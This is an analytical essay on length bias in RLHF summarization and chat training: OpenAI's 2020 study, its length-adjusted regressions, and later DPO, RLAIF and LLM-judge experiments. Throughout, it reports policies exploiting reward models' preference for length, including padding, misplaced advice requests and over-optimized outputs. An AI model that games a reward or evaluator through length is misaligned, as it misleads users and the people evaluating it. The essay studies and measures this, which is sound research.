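The filter mainly served to make the policies' summaries and the references overlap in length. Comparing two systems at equal length requires some pairs of summaries with similar lengths. The policies tended to write close to the 48-token limit, so if most of the references had been 12 tokens long, there would have been almost no such pairs. A policy's summary could still be nearly twice as long as the reference, so the filter reduced the length confound without removing it.

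The researchers had also noticed that references of fewer than 16 tokens were usually poor. They later checked this with their reward model, which scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 points lower on average. With a gap of that size, labelers would be expected to choose the discarded summary about 38% of the time. The check is not independent, because the reward model gave some credit for length and the filter had removed the shortest summaries. But the filter did make the policies' task harder by removing weak references, and it would have removed the seven-word reference from 2019 that ends in "love magic".

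The 48-token limit also applied to the policies. In a later reproduction of the 2020 study, Hugging Face found that the summaries it examined from OpenAI's original model always ended before the limit. Hugging Face suspects that OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that had not ended by then, as it did in 2019. If so, the penalty trained the policies to finish within the limit but did not reward them for making summaries any shorter.

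The filter did not apply to the summaries that labelers compared to produce the training data. Those summaries have up to 169 tokens, according to Hugging Face, while the filtered references have at most 53, counted with the same tokenizer. The chosen summaries had a median length of 32 tokens, and the rejected ones had a median of 30.

### The regression

To adjust the Reddit results, Stiennon and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome was which summary the labeler preferred. The factors were the identities of the two policies (the human writers of the references count as one) and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. The paper describes the model in words, which correspond to

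$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\left(\alpha_A-\alpha_B+\gamma\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two summaries, and $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ measure how much labelers like each policy's summaries apart from their length. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much length matters. Because the formula uses the ratio of the lengths, going from 15 tokens to 30 counts the same as going from 24 to 48. Taking the logarithm of that ratio makes the formula symmetrical, since swapping the two summaries only reverses the logarithm's sign.

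The researchers fit the model by choosing the values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ that best predict the labelers' choices. They then set the length term to zero, as if both summaries had been equally long, which gives the length-controlled preference, $\sigma(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$. Developers of chatbot leaderboards later made similar adjustments.

For the larger policy against the references, the adjustment lowered the preference from 70% to 65%. In log odds, 70% is $\log(0.70/0.30)$, or 0.85, and 65% is 0.62. The length term was therefore worth about 0.23. Stiennon and colleagues print neither $\gamma$ nor the average lengths of the Reddit summaries, so a worked example has to assume one of them. If the policy's summaries were 30% longer than the references on average, then

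$$\gamma\approx\frac{0.23}{\log 1.3}=\frac{0.23}{0.26}\approx 0.87$$

The coefficient of 0.87 comes from the unrounded figures. With this coefficient, a policy whose summaries were as good as its rival's but 30% longer would win 56% of comparisons, and one whose equally good summaries were twice as long would win 65%.

The 30% is an assumption. At 15%, $\gamma$ would be about 1.6, and at 50% it would be about 0.56. It can hardly be below 0.33, because the limits of 24 and 48 tokens keep the average ratio under 2. For one short post that the paper prints in full, about a first date at the beach, the larger policy's summary is 28 words, a third longer than the 21-word reference.

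The assumed $\gamma$ of 0.87 also fits the labelers' choices between two summaries from the same policy. In those pairs $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ are equal and cancel, so the formula depends only on length. Labelers chose the longer summary in 56.9% of pairs from the larger supervised model and 55.8% of pairs from the larger human-feedback policy. The formula gives these rates if the longer summary was typically 38% longer than the shorter one for the supervised model and 31% longer for the human-feedback policy, which is plausible for summaries of this size.

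Such pairs make up about two-fifths of the comparisons in the final reward models' training data. They are useful for estimating $\gamma$ because neither summary comes from a better system. The paper describes the regression's data only as "our dataset of human comparisons". That dataset must have included some evaluation results, since the training data contain no summaries from the final policies.

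### Results on Reddit

Adjusting for length lowered labelers' preference for the larger policy's summaries over the references from about 70% to about 65%. That is a quarter of the 20 points above an even split, consistent with OpenAI's statement in its announcement that length explained "a minority of our gains".

Length explained about a third of the policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size, which suggests that the adjustment also raised the supervised model's score. A supervised model about twice as large scored 43% against the references before any adjustment. If the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model scored about the same, the policy led it by 27 points, and length accounted for about nine of them. The adjustment lowered the policy's own score by only five points, so it must have raised the supervised model's by about four. That would happen if the supervised model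 wrote shorter summaries than the human posters did.

The conclusion that the policy beat the references does not depend on the assumed 30%. To bring the policy's score down to 50%, the length term would have to be 0.85 in log odds instead of 0.23, so length would have to matter 3.7 times as much as the regression estimated.

Stiennon and colleagues also sorted the summaries by length and compared the systems within each range. The larger policy beat both the supervised model and the references at every length. This check is cruder than the regression, but it doesn't assume that length has the same effect throughout.

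Hugging Face's reproduction gave a similar result with different models and a different judge. The researchers trained policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, compare the policies' summaries with the references. The policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models and won more often. When the researchers grouped summaries by length relative to the reference, the policies still won more often in every group. Longer summaries also won more often, and the researchers left open whether GPT-3.5 favored length or the longer summaries were better.

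In one experiment, the researchers added an optional step that rescales the rewards within each batch. The resulting policies won less often, but they also wrote shorter summaries. Among summaries of similar length, the policies with and without this step did about equally well, so the difference in length explained most of the drop in win rate.

### Ratings of news summaries

For news articles, Stiennon and colleagues could not rely on overlap. Their policies had learned to write for Reddit's 48-token limit, and they wrote about half as many tokens per article as models trained on news summaries. So they used labelers' ratings instead and fitted a straight line for each source of summaries:

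$$\text{rating}=a+b\times\frac{\text{length in characters}}{100}$$

The slope $b$ is the change in rating points associated with 100 extra characters. Each source has its own slope, whereas the Reddit regression had one length coefficient for all policies.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating | Points per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model trained on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
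| Supervised model trained on Reddit, 1.3 billion | 138 | 4.26 | 0.68 |
| Pretrained model, 1.3 billion | 141 | 4.11 | 0.63 |
| Pretrained model, 6.7 billion | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| Human-feedback policy, 1.3 billion | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| Human-feedback policy, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Supervised model trained on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
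| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

An extra 100 characters was associated with a score 0.87 points higher for the larger policy, whose summaries averaged 175 characters, but only 0.14 points higher for the references, which averaged 314. (The 0.87 in the Reddit example has different units, so the match is a coincidence.) Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference, because a one-sentence summary of a long article usually omits something important that three or four bullet points may cover.

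Shortness can't fully explain the policies' steeper slopes, because the supervised and pretrained models wrote even shorter summaries and most of their slopes are well below the policies'. If labelers had simply rewarded length, summaries of similar length should have had similar slopes. Perhaps extra length improved the policies' summaries more than it improved the other models'.

The contrast also looks smaller when the spread of lengths is taken into account. The larger policy's summaries had a standard deviation of 30 characters, so a typical difference in length corresponded to a difference of about 0.26 points. The references varied more, with a standard deviation of 119 characters, and a typical difference in their length corresponded to 0.17 points.

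Stiennon and colleagues concluded that their policies would do even better on news if they wrote more. OpenAI's announcement went further and said that, with length controlled, labelers rated the larger policy's news summaries above the references. Whether that is true depends on which slope one uses. Lengthening the policy's summaries to 314 characters at the policy's own rate gives

$$5.25+1.39\times0.87\approx6.46$$

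which is far above the references' 5.54. Shortening the references to 175 characters at their rate gives

$$5.54-1.39\times0.14\approx5.35$$

which is slightly above the policy's 5.25. The policy comes out ahead if 100 characters are worth more than about 0.21 points. Every slope in the table except the references' own is above that level, so OpenAI's claim may be right. But the calculation that favors the policy reaches much further beyond the data. It requires summaries more than four standard deviations longer than the policy's average, while a 175-character reference is only a little more than one standard deviation below the references' average. The policy's line also can't continue for long, because it would reach the maximum rating of 7 at about 376 characters, still well short of lead-3's average. The same kind of calculation produced the adjusted score for lead-3 described earlier,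 with the same dependence on the choice of slope.

The slopes may reflect differences between articles as well as the labelers' response to length. Each model wrote its most probable summary of an article, so short and long summaries from the same source mostly describe different articles, and articles that are easier to summarize may also be more likely to get long summaries. The paper gives no margins of error for the slopes.

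### What disappears along with length

A length-controlled preference estimates which system would write the better summary in the same space. That is useful to know, but it is a different question from which system wrote the better summary. Suppose training taught a policy to include one more important fact, which takes ten tokens, and labelers prefer the summary because of it. The regression assigns much of this improvement to length, so setting the length term to zero removes that part along with any bias toward longer summaries.

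The regression treats extra words the same way whether or not they add important information. The policy's beach summary ends "I'm a bit nervous and excited. Thanks!", and those seven words account for all of its extra length. The reference conveys the writer's nerves with one word, "terrified", and "Thanks!" adds nothing about the date, so an adjustment that discounted this ending would be fair. In the wedding-dress example, the longer summary used its extra words to cover the bridal party, an important part of the post.

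Stiennon and colleagues avoided calling 65% the true figure. They described the target length as implicitly part of the summarizing task, since a reader might want brevity or coverage depending on the purpose. If coverage drove much of the labelers' preference for length, the adjustment removed too much, and the policy's advantage was closer to 70%. The adjustment would have removed too little if long summaries in the data tended to contain more errors, because labelers would have rejected some of them for those errors and $\gamma$ would understate their preference for length itself.

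A regression on existing summaries can't fully separate these effects, because summaries that differ in length also differ in other ways. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) make this point about reward models in *RATE*. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a researcher who compares average scores will mistake an effect of typos for an effect of sentiment. They propose having a language model rewrite each text to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels side effects that occur in both, such as corrected spelling. They found that other attributes strongly distorted the estimates when they compared average scores or compared originals with a single rewrite.

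This method would be hard to apply to length. It assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in either direction, but lengthening a summary tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them. The instructions would have to require extra words without extra content. The labelers' edits in the 2020 study came closer to a controlled test than the regression did, but they were meant to improve the summaries, so they also changed the content.

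### One coefficient for every policy

The Reddit regression assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect whoever wrote the summaries. The news ratings cast doubt on this, since the steepest slope in the table is nine times the shallowest. If length mattered twice as much for the larger policy's summaries as for the average pair, the adjusted preference would be about 60% instead of 65%, and if it mattered half as much, about 68%. So the policy would still lead the references even if the assumption were fairly inaccurate, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

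The length adjustment is harder to check when a policy consistently writes up to the limit, because there are few short summaries to show how it would have done with less space. If a policy's summaries were always exactly 30% longer than the references, those comparisons could not show whether it won through length or through better writing. Any combination of the two that produced the observed 70% win rate would fit equally well. The regression would then have to estimate $\gamma$ from other policies' summaries, so the assumption that all policies share the same $\gamma$ would matter most in this case.

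The filter prevented the worst of this on Reddit by removing very short references. However, comparisons at equal length come mostly from posts with references near the upper end of the length range. People who summarize their own post in 45 tokens may have more complicated stories, or take more care, than people who use 25. The regression has no term for these differences.

### The reward model did not change

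The adjustment changed only the evaluation, so the reward model still gave higher scores to longer summaries and the policy still wrote them. The 65% is therefore an estimate for a hypothetical policy that writes as well as the real one but at the length of the references. A policy trained on a reward without the preference for length might have done better than 65% at that length, because it would have learned to choose what to leave out.

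The adjustment also doesn't remove the effect of labelers' other preferences, which matters because the same people apparently made both the choices used in training and the final judgments. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *on learning to summarize*, compared this to testing a model on its training data. Nostalgebraist thought the result showed little, because it would have been alarming if a model trained on the labelers' preferences had not pleased them more than one trained on Reddit summaries. Controlling for length only partly answers this objection, since if the labelers also liked a certain tone or closing questions, the policy would still benefit from those preferences at equal length.

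NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the study, published the reviews, and none of the four reviewers raised length as a possible explanation for the results. One mentioned length in passing, as something easier to quantify than quality. Another noticed that lead-3 had outscored the policies on news and asked whether the models were ineffective there or the dataset was at fault, but didn't mention that lead-3's summaries were far longer. The conference's overall assessment doesn't discuss length either, though it passes on complaints that the paper had too much in its appendix, which is where it explains the regression.

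Other researchers have preferred to report length instead of adjusting results for it. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compared recent systems for summarizing news and found large differences in average length that ROUGE scores often did not reflect. One system's summaries were about 40% longer than another's, although the two had very similar ROUGE-1 scores. All the systems it analyzed on the CNN and Daily Mail articles wrote longer summaries than the references, which could be a drawback for readers who want concise ones. The paper recommends treating length as a separate aspect of quality so that readers can decide how much brevity matters to them.

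## Later experiments on the same Reddit data

OpenAI released its 2020 comparisons along with many of its models' summaries, and other researchers have since trained models on them. These researchers used different training methods, models and judges, but their models' summaries still got longer, by more than one would expect from the labelers' choices alone. Correcting for length reduced the models' gains but did not eliminate them.

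### Summaries grew again

Hugging Face followed the original procedure most closely. Its policies wrote longer summaries than its supervised models and also won more often at similar lengths. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time.

In one printed example, the writer of the post has been with a girlfriend for five years and has fallen for a friend. The smallest supervised model's summary, at 18 words, mentions only the feelings for the friend. The corresponding policy wrote 31 words, adding the five-year relationship and ending with "What do I do? Completely lost". Most readers would probably prefer the longer summary, and with good reason, because the dilemma makes little sense without the relationship.

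Other teams replaced parts of the procedure. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) dropped reinforcement learning. Their supervised model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a larger model trained on OpenAI's comparisons ranked them. They then trained the supervised model to make the higher-ranked summary in a pair more probable than the lower-ranked one, up to a set margin. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) kept reinforcement learning but trained one of their policies without human labels. They had PaLM 2, a Google language model, choose between the summaries in OpenAI's dataset, and trained a reward model on its choices. They trained a second policy using the original labelers' choices.

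| | Average length before | Average length after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 6.7-billion policy, as counted by Zhao and colleagues | 24.6 words | 33.0 words | 34% |
| Zhao and colleagues, trained on ranked summaries | 23.6 words | 37.5 to 38.6 words | About 60% |
| Lee and colleagues, human labels | 132 characters | 161 characters | 22% |
| Lee and colleagues, PaLM 2's labels | 132 characters | 164 characters | 24% |

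*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In place of the reward, DPO uses $\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, which measures how much a summary's probability has risen since the start of training. For each pair, it trains the policy to increase this value for the preferred summary relative to the rejected one.

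Length grew most under DPO. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trained models wrote about twice as much, on average, as the summaries in the data. The preferred summaries in OpenAI's dataset averaged 37.9 tokens, only 8% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 35.2. The DPO models could write up to 512 tokens, whereas OpenAI's policies stopped before 48. OpenAI's limit may therefore have hidden how long its own policies' summaries would have become.

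PaLM 2's labels lengthened the summaries as much as people's did. This makes it harder to blame the growth on hurried labelers, because fatigue and hourly pay don't affect a language model. PaLM 2 may have had its own length bias, or the longer summaries may have been better. Its prompt listed coverage among the qualities to consider.

Some of the added length was worthless. Both of Lee and colleagues' policies often ended their summaries with stray periods or spaces, which the researchers deleted before showing the summaries to people. Several summaries from the policy trained on PaLM 2's labels ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post asked nothing like that. OpenAI's smaller reward model had also favored misplaced requests for advice. The two projects used the same posts but different labelers, so the pattern may come from the posts, many of which do ask for advice.

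Still, longer summaries didn't reliably score higher. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one model to imitate the summaries that OpenAI's labelers had preferred, and another to imitate the best of eight summaries it generated for each post. The first model's summaries averaged 31.2 words, and the ranking model ranked them above the references 52% of the time. The second model's summaries averaged 28.3 words and ranked above the references 65% of the time. In the team's main method, ranking 64 summaries per post instead of eight added about two and a half words to the average length but barely raised the win rate.

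### How much of the gain was length

Zhao and colleagues had crowd workers compare four summaries of each of 100 posts. The workers chose the main method's summary 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the summaries from the other two models 5% each. They also judged 96.6% of the main method's summaries factual, compared with 94.9% of the supervised model's, so its longer summaries were not less factual. The main method still performed better when the researchers grouped the summaries by length relative to the reference.

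Its lead over OpenAI's policy was less secure. A version whose summaries averaged 36.9 words beat OpenAI's 33-word summaries 66% of the time, but at similar lengths the two did about equally well. Length can't fully explain the results here either, because another version wrote longer summaries, averaging 38.4 words, and won only 56% of the time.

The word counts also allow a better estimate of OpenAI's own length adjustment, since the original paper gave no average lengths. The references averaged 27.1 words, so the policy's summaries were about 22% longer rather than the 30% assumed earlier. The length coefficient would then be about 1.2 instead of 0.87. The supervised model's summaries were shorter than the human posters', as the adjusted results had implied.

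Lee and colleagues made a similar adjustment and lost much more to it.

| Lee and colleagues' comparisons | Before adjustment | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on human labels, against the supervised model | 73% | 61% |
| Policy trained on PaLM 2's labels, against the supervised model | 71% | 59% |
| PaLM 2's labels, against human labels | 50% | 47% |

In Lee and colleagues' study, adjusting for length removed more than half of each policy's margin above an even split with the supervised model. In OpenAI's study, the adjustment lowered the larger policy's win rate against the references from about 70% to about 65%, removing only a quarter of its margin. Converted to the same scale, Lee and colleagues' length coefficient would be roughly 2.4 to 2.8, at least twice OpenAI's. Their evaluators may have cared more about length, or the longer summaries may have been better in other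 ways.

The calculation may also exaggerate the effect. OpenAI used the logarithm of the length ratio, while Lee and colleagues used the ratio. If one summary is twice as long as the other, the ratio is 2 or 0.5 depending on which policy comes first, which averages 1.25. Ratios therefore tend to average more than 1 even when two policies write summaries of the same average length, and setting the ratio to 1 lowers the score of whichever policy comes first. This may be why the policy trained on PaLM 2's labels lost three points in the last row, although its summaries were only three characters longer than the other policy's.

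Lee and colleagues call their adjustment imperfect and say it would be more principled to train all the policies to write summaries of similar length.

### GPT-4 as a judge

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many later studies used a language model to pick the better summary. Their results therefore depend partly on the model's own preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* compared the judgments of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students and recent graduates in technical fields.

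The researchers tried two prompts with GPT-4. In the simple one, they asked which summary better covered the most important points of the post. In the concise one, they added that a summary should leave out unimportant details and that a good summary is "both precise and concise". They added this because GPT-4, given the simple prompt, chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

All three comparisons below have the same opponent, a policy trained with PPO that always wrote its most probable next token (temperature 0).

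| | DPO policy | Supervised model | PPO policy at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate according to people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement between people and GPT-4, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement between people and GPT-4, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
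| Agreement between two people | 65% | Not measured | 87% |

GPT-4 narrowly preferred the PPO policy to the DPO policy when given the simple prompt, but with the concise prompt it preferred the DPO policy, as people did. People may have disliked repetition like that in one printed PPO summary, where the writer asks three times, in slightly different words, how to make things up to their parents or make them happy.

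The concise prompt brought GPT-4's win rates closer to people's in two of the three comparisons, but it hardly changed how often GPT-4 and a person chose the same summary. Agreement fell by three percentage points in one comparison, rose by two in another and fell by one in the third. Each comparison had between 122 and 272 human judgments, so changes this small could easily be due to chance. The prompt seems to have corrected an overall bias in GPT-4's choices without making it better at predicting which summary a person would choose.

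It also left an 11-point gap for the supervised model, which people chose more often than GPT-4 did. If that model wrote shorter summaries than the PPO policy, as supervised models did in the other experiments, GPT-4 may have kept some of its bias toward longer summaries.

The agreement in the last column is high partly because nearly everyone rejected those summaries. A person and GPT-4 choosing independently at the rates shown would agree about 74% of the time. In the comparison with the DPO policy, where the choice was closer, GPT-4 agreed with people at least as often as two people agreed with each other. This supports using GPT-4 in place of a single volunteer, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's judgments are unaffected by length.

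The prompt matters for the other studies too. Park and colleagues print the simple version. Hugging Face told GPT-3.5 to disregard irrelevant details in the summaries, but replaced the sentence about concision with a request to judge accuracy, coverage and coherence. Those instructions give a legitimate reason to prefer longer summaries, which may be why longer summaries won more often. However, GPT-3.5 still rejected most summaries with obvious defects. Two of the smallest policies had over-optimized their reward and begun running words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time.

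Hugging Face's largest reward models were trained on the choices of OpenAI's labelers, but they chose the same summary as the labelers only 69% of the time and the same one as GPT-3.5 about 77% of the time. This could be because the labelers were inconsistent, or because the reward models and GPT-3.5 both followed a cue such as length more consistently than the labelers did.

### Ratings without the source

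A person who rates a summary highly may be responding to how well it represents the source, or may just like that kind of text. To separate the two, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* had crowd workers rate 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles on a scale from 1 to 5. The workers saw the article in one version of the task and only the summaries in another.

Having the article made surprisingly little difference to the ratings. The systems' average ratings with and without it had a correlation of 0.926, out of a maximum of 1. Average summary length had a correlation of 0.833 with the ratings given without the article and 0.875 with those given with it.

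Length doesn't fully explain the match between the two versions. The correlation between them is still about 0.74 after controlling for length, so the workers must have had other preferences that didn't depend on the article. In a smaller comparison, summaries from GPT-3 and from BART, an earlier model, both averaged 69.5 words. The workers preferred GPT-3's whether or not they could see the article.

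Some of these preferences are reasonable. A clear, informative summary looks good before anyone reads the article and usually still does afterward. Showing workers the article did not weaken the correlation with length, as it should have if they had favored length only because they couldn't check the content. But with only 12 systems, a difference between 0.833 and 0.875 means little.

Individual ratings are more concerning. The researchers looked at four workers who had each rated summaries of about 20 articles. On average, a worker's ratings with the article correlated more strongly with their own ratings without it (0.404) than with other workers' ratings with it (0.188), so personal taste predicted a rating better than the judgment of other people who had read the same article.

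A third version of the task measured how closely each summary matched the reference. Longer summaries tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.55. All 12 systems wrote more than the references, and anything extra reduced the match, so the correlation isn't evidence that short summaries were better. It does show that the task can determine whether length raises or lowers scores.

These experiments used news summaries and crowd workers, while OpenAI used Reddit posts and trained labelers. OpenAI's labelers also read the summaries before the post, although they did so to catch ambiguities. Repeating some of their comparisons without the posts would show how many of their choices depended on reading the post.

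### Charging for each token

Instead of correcting win rates afterward, Park and colleagues changed the training. They subtracted a charge of $\alpha$ for every token from the reward and worked out the corresponding loss for DPO:

$$\text{loss}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\right)\right]$$

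Here $y_w$ is the preferred summary, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $|y|$ is the length of summary $y$ in tokens. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

Adding the preferred summary's length to the formula discourages length because the added term accounts for part of the labeler's choice, which leaves the policy less to learn from that choice. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and training has just begun, so that $\pi$ and $\rho$ are equal. If the preferred summary is 10 tokens longer than the other, the formula gives it a 62% chance of winning, and the pair changes the policy relatively little. If it is 10 tokens shorter, the formula gives it a 38% chance, and the pair gets about 1.65 times as much weight in the policy's update.

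Park and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter models this way and had GPT-4 compare 256 summaries from each with the summaries labelers had preferred. The length penalty kept summaries much closer in length to the supervised model's. At the same $\beta$, it lowered the win rate slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. Because GPT-4 was given the simple prompt, its preference for longer summaries could also explain a small drop.

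A fairer test compares models that write equally long summaries. Ordinary DPO also writes shorter summaries when $\beta$ is higher, because the policy stays closer to the starting model. A model with a low $\beta$ and a length penalty wrote summaries about as long as those from a model with a higher $\beta$ and no penalty, but it did close to 15% better and had moved farther from the starting model. Raising $\beta$ suppresses useful changes along with the growth in length, while a length penalty preserves more of the useful changes.

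The printed samples illustrate the difference, but the researchers chose cases where the model trained with a length penalty won and the others lost. In one post, a woman married for 17 years complains that her husband never wants a date night. Ordinary DPO produced a 112-word summary that called the husband a "boyfriend of two years" and repeated the complaint about his dream job. The model trained with the penalty wrote 38 words and described the marriage correctly.

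Park and colleagues also looked for the cause by comparing DPO's built-in reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, with summary length. The two had little or no correlation on the labeled summaries, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation on the policies' own output. They concluded that the policies exploit a length bias that appears only outside the training data. But some of that correlation would appear even if the policies had no preference for length, because the reward is a sum over tokens. Each token in a policy's own output adds a positive amount on average, since the policy tends to choose tokens that training has made more probable, so longer outputs tend to score higher.

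Zhao and colleagues had seen a similar result when they trained directly on OpenAI's labeled pairs instead of on their own model's ranked summaries. Length kept increasing without leveling off. They suspected this happened because the labeled summaries came from other models and were too unlike their own model's. They had to use the ranking model to choose when to stop training, and the resulting summaries averaged 41 words.

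Later tests of length-regularized training on data other than Reddit summaries gave mixed results. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reported that a different modification of DPO shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and improved performance. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reported that Park and colleagues' method reduced average length only from 1,709 to 1,613 (about 6%).

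Corrections can also go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two ways of removing length's influence on a reward model more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) aims more modestly to keep wordiness alone from making a reward model prefer a wrong answer. It tests this with math questions, whose answers can become longer without becoming less correct. Reddit summaries are harder to test this cleanly, because a longer summary usually says something more about the post.

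Some recent summarization studies set a target length. *HAEPO* (2025) trained models on the Reddit posts with a reward that included closeness to the target. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) added a similar reward after early summaries of news and other documents ran to as much as five times the target length. This reward is 1 at the target length and falls exponentially with the relative error, so a summary 50% too long gets 0.61.

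*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead limited Reddit summaries to 50 tokens and had GPT-4 compare them with the references. A limit keeps summaries from growing ever longer, but it doesn't make them the same length as the references. OpenAI's 2020 policy had a slightly lower limit, and its summaries were still about 22% longer than the references.

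## Length in the training of chat assistants

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it acknowledged that the model was "often excessively verbose" and gave two causes (OpenAI, 2022). One was a bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". These trainers did the same job as labelers. The other was over-optimization, for which OpenAI cited the 2020 summarization study and the later work by Gao and colleagues.

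The announcement gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributed. A third possible cause is that the model learned to write at length from example conversations, which trainers wrote before any reinforcement learning, playing both the user and the assistant.

A preference for length could also lengthen chat responses more than it could lengthen summaries. ChatGPT used the methods of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose responses could run to about 1,000 tokens, whereas the summarizing policies of 2020 had to stop before 48 tokens.

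### What OpenAI had asked labelers to reward

Labelers on OpenAI's earlier projects sometimes had good reason to choose the longer answer. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Labelers compared two answers at a time, each with its references. The instructions gave five criteria in rough order of priority:

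1. whether the answer contained unsupported information
2. whether it answered the core question
3. whether it offered additional helpful information, even if this did not answer the question directly
4. whether it was coherent and cited its references correctly
5. how much irrelevant information it contained

Extra information therefore counted in an answer's favor, and irrelevant information was usually the least important fault. A labeler undecided between a short answer and a longer one with some useful background should normally have chosen the longer one.

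Haste is unlikely to explain any preference labelers had for longer answers, because they were paid by the hour, spent about ten minutes on each comparison, and agreed with researchers 74% of the time. Nakano and colleagues surveyed labelers about the shortcuts they had found, but published only the survey's numerical ratings. Nakano and colleagues did not analyze whether labelers preferred longer answers.

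Length may have helped the model's answers beat human ones. A separate group of contractors preferred the best model's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. In one randomly chosen example, someone asks why society considers certain words bad. The model's answer is about 130 words long, while the Reddit answer is a 34-word podcast recommendation. But the Reddit answer also doesn't answer the question, so a reader who didn't care about length would probably have preferred the model's answer too.

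*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, includes an excerpt from the labelers' instructions for the final evaluation, which list "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. The instructions changed during the project, so labelers may not have seen this line when they supplied the training data. Labelers also answered eleven yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it gave harmful advice, but none concerned wordiness.

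The paper suggests that one wordy habit may have come from the labelers' instructions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT gave a 97-word answer that was mostly about unpredictable factors and mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that this led labelers to favor answers that hedged, which the reward model then learned to favor too. If they were right, the labelers had followed their instructions, and the instructions were at fault. The researchers did not test this by changing the instructions.

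### Longer answers accounted for much of the reward

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from this kind of training came from length. They used PPO to fine-tune Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of preferences. The first was the comparisons from WebGPT. The second, Stack, came from the technical question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where the answer with more votes counted as preferred. In the third, RLCD, a language model wrote one reply from a prompt asking for a good reply and another from a prompt asking for a bad one, and the pair was labelled by prompt, with no person choosing between them.

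| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Paid labelers | Website users' votes | Prompts to a language model |
| Number of comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Increase in average reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the increase not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

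To calculate the last row, the researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. They call the weighted average of these differences the non-length reward gain:

$$\text{NRG}=\frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}}-\bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

Here $b$ is a length group, $n_b$ is the number of answers in it from both models, and the two $\bar r_b$ terms are the average rewards in that group after and before training. Suppose every short answer scores 0 and every long answer scores 1, and training raises long answers from 20% to 80% of the total. The average reward rises by 0.6, but the non-length gain is zero because neither group's average has changed. The share in the table is the non-length gain divided by the total increase in average reward.

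The 2% for WebGPT is based on little data, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. The researchers therefore also trained policies with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. The share of the reward gain not due to length rose to 15%, but the total gain was much smaller, so the non-length gain was still only 0.03, compared with 0.02 in the standard run.

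The 53% for Stack may partly reflect a limit on length, since a policy that has no room to write more can raise its reward only in other ways. Answers in the evaluation could not exceed 256 tokens, and the trained policy's answers averaged about that length, so nearly all of them must have reached the limit. Several printed examples break off mid-sentence.

The non-length gain is also calculated entirely from the reward model's scores. It shows how the policy obtained its reward, but not whether people would find the answers better.

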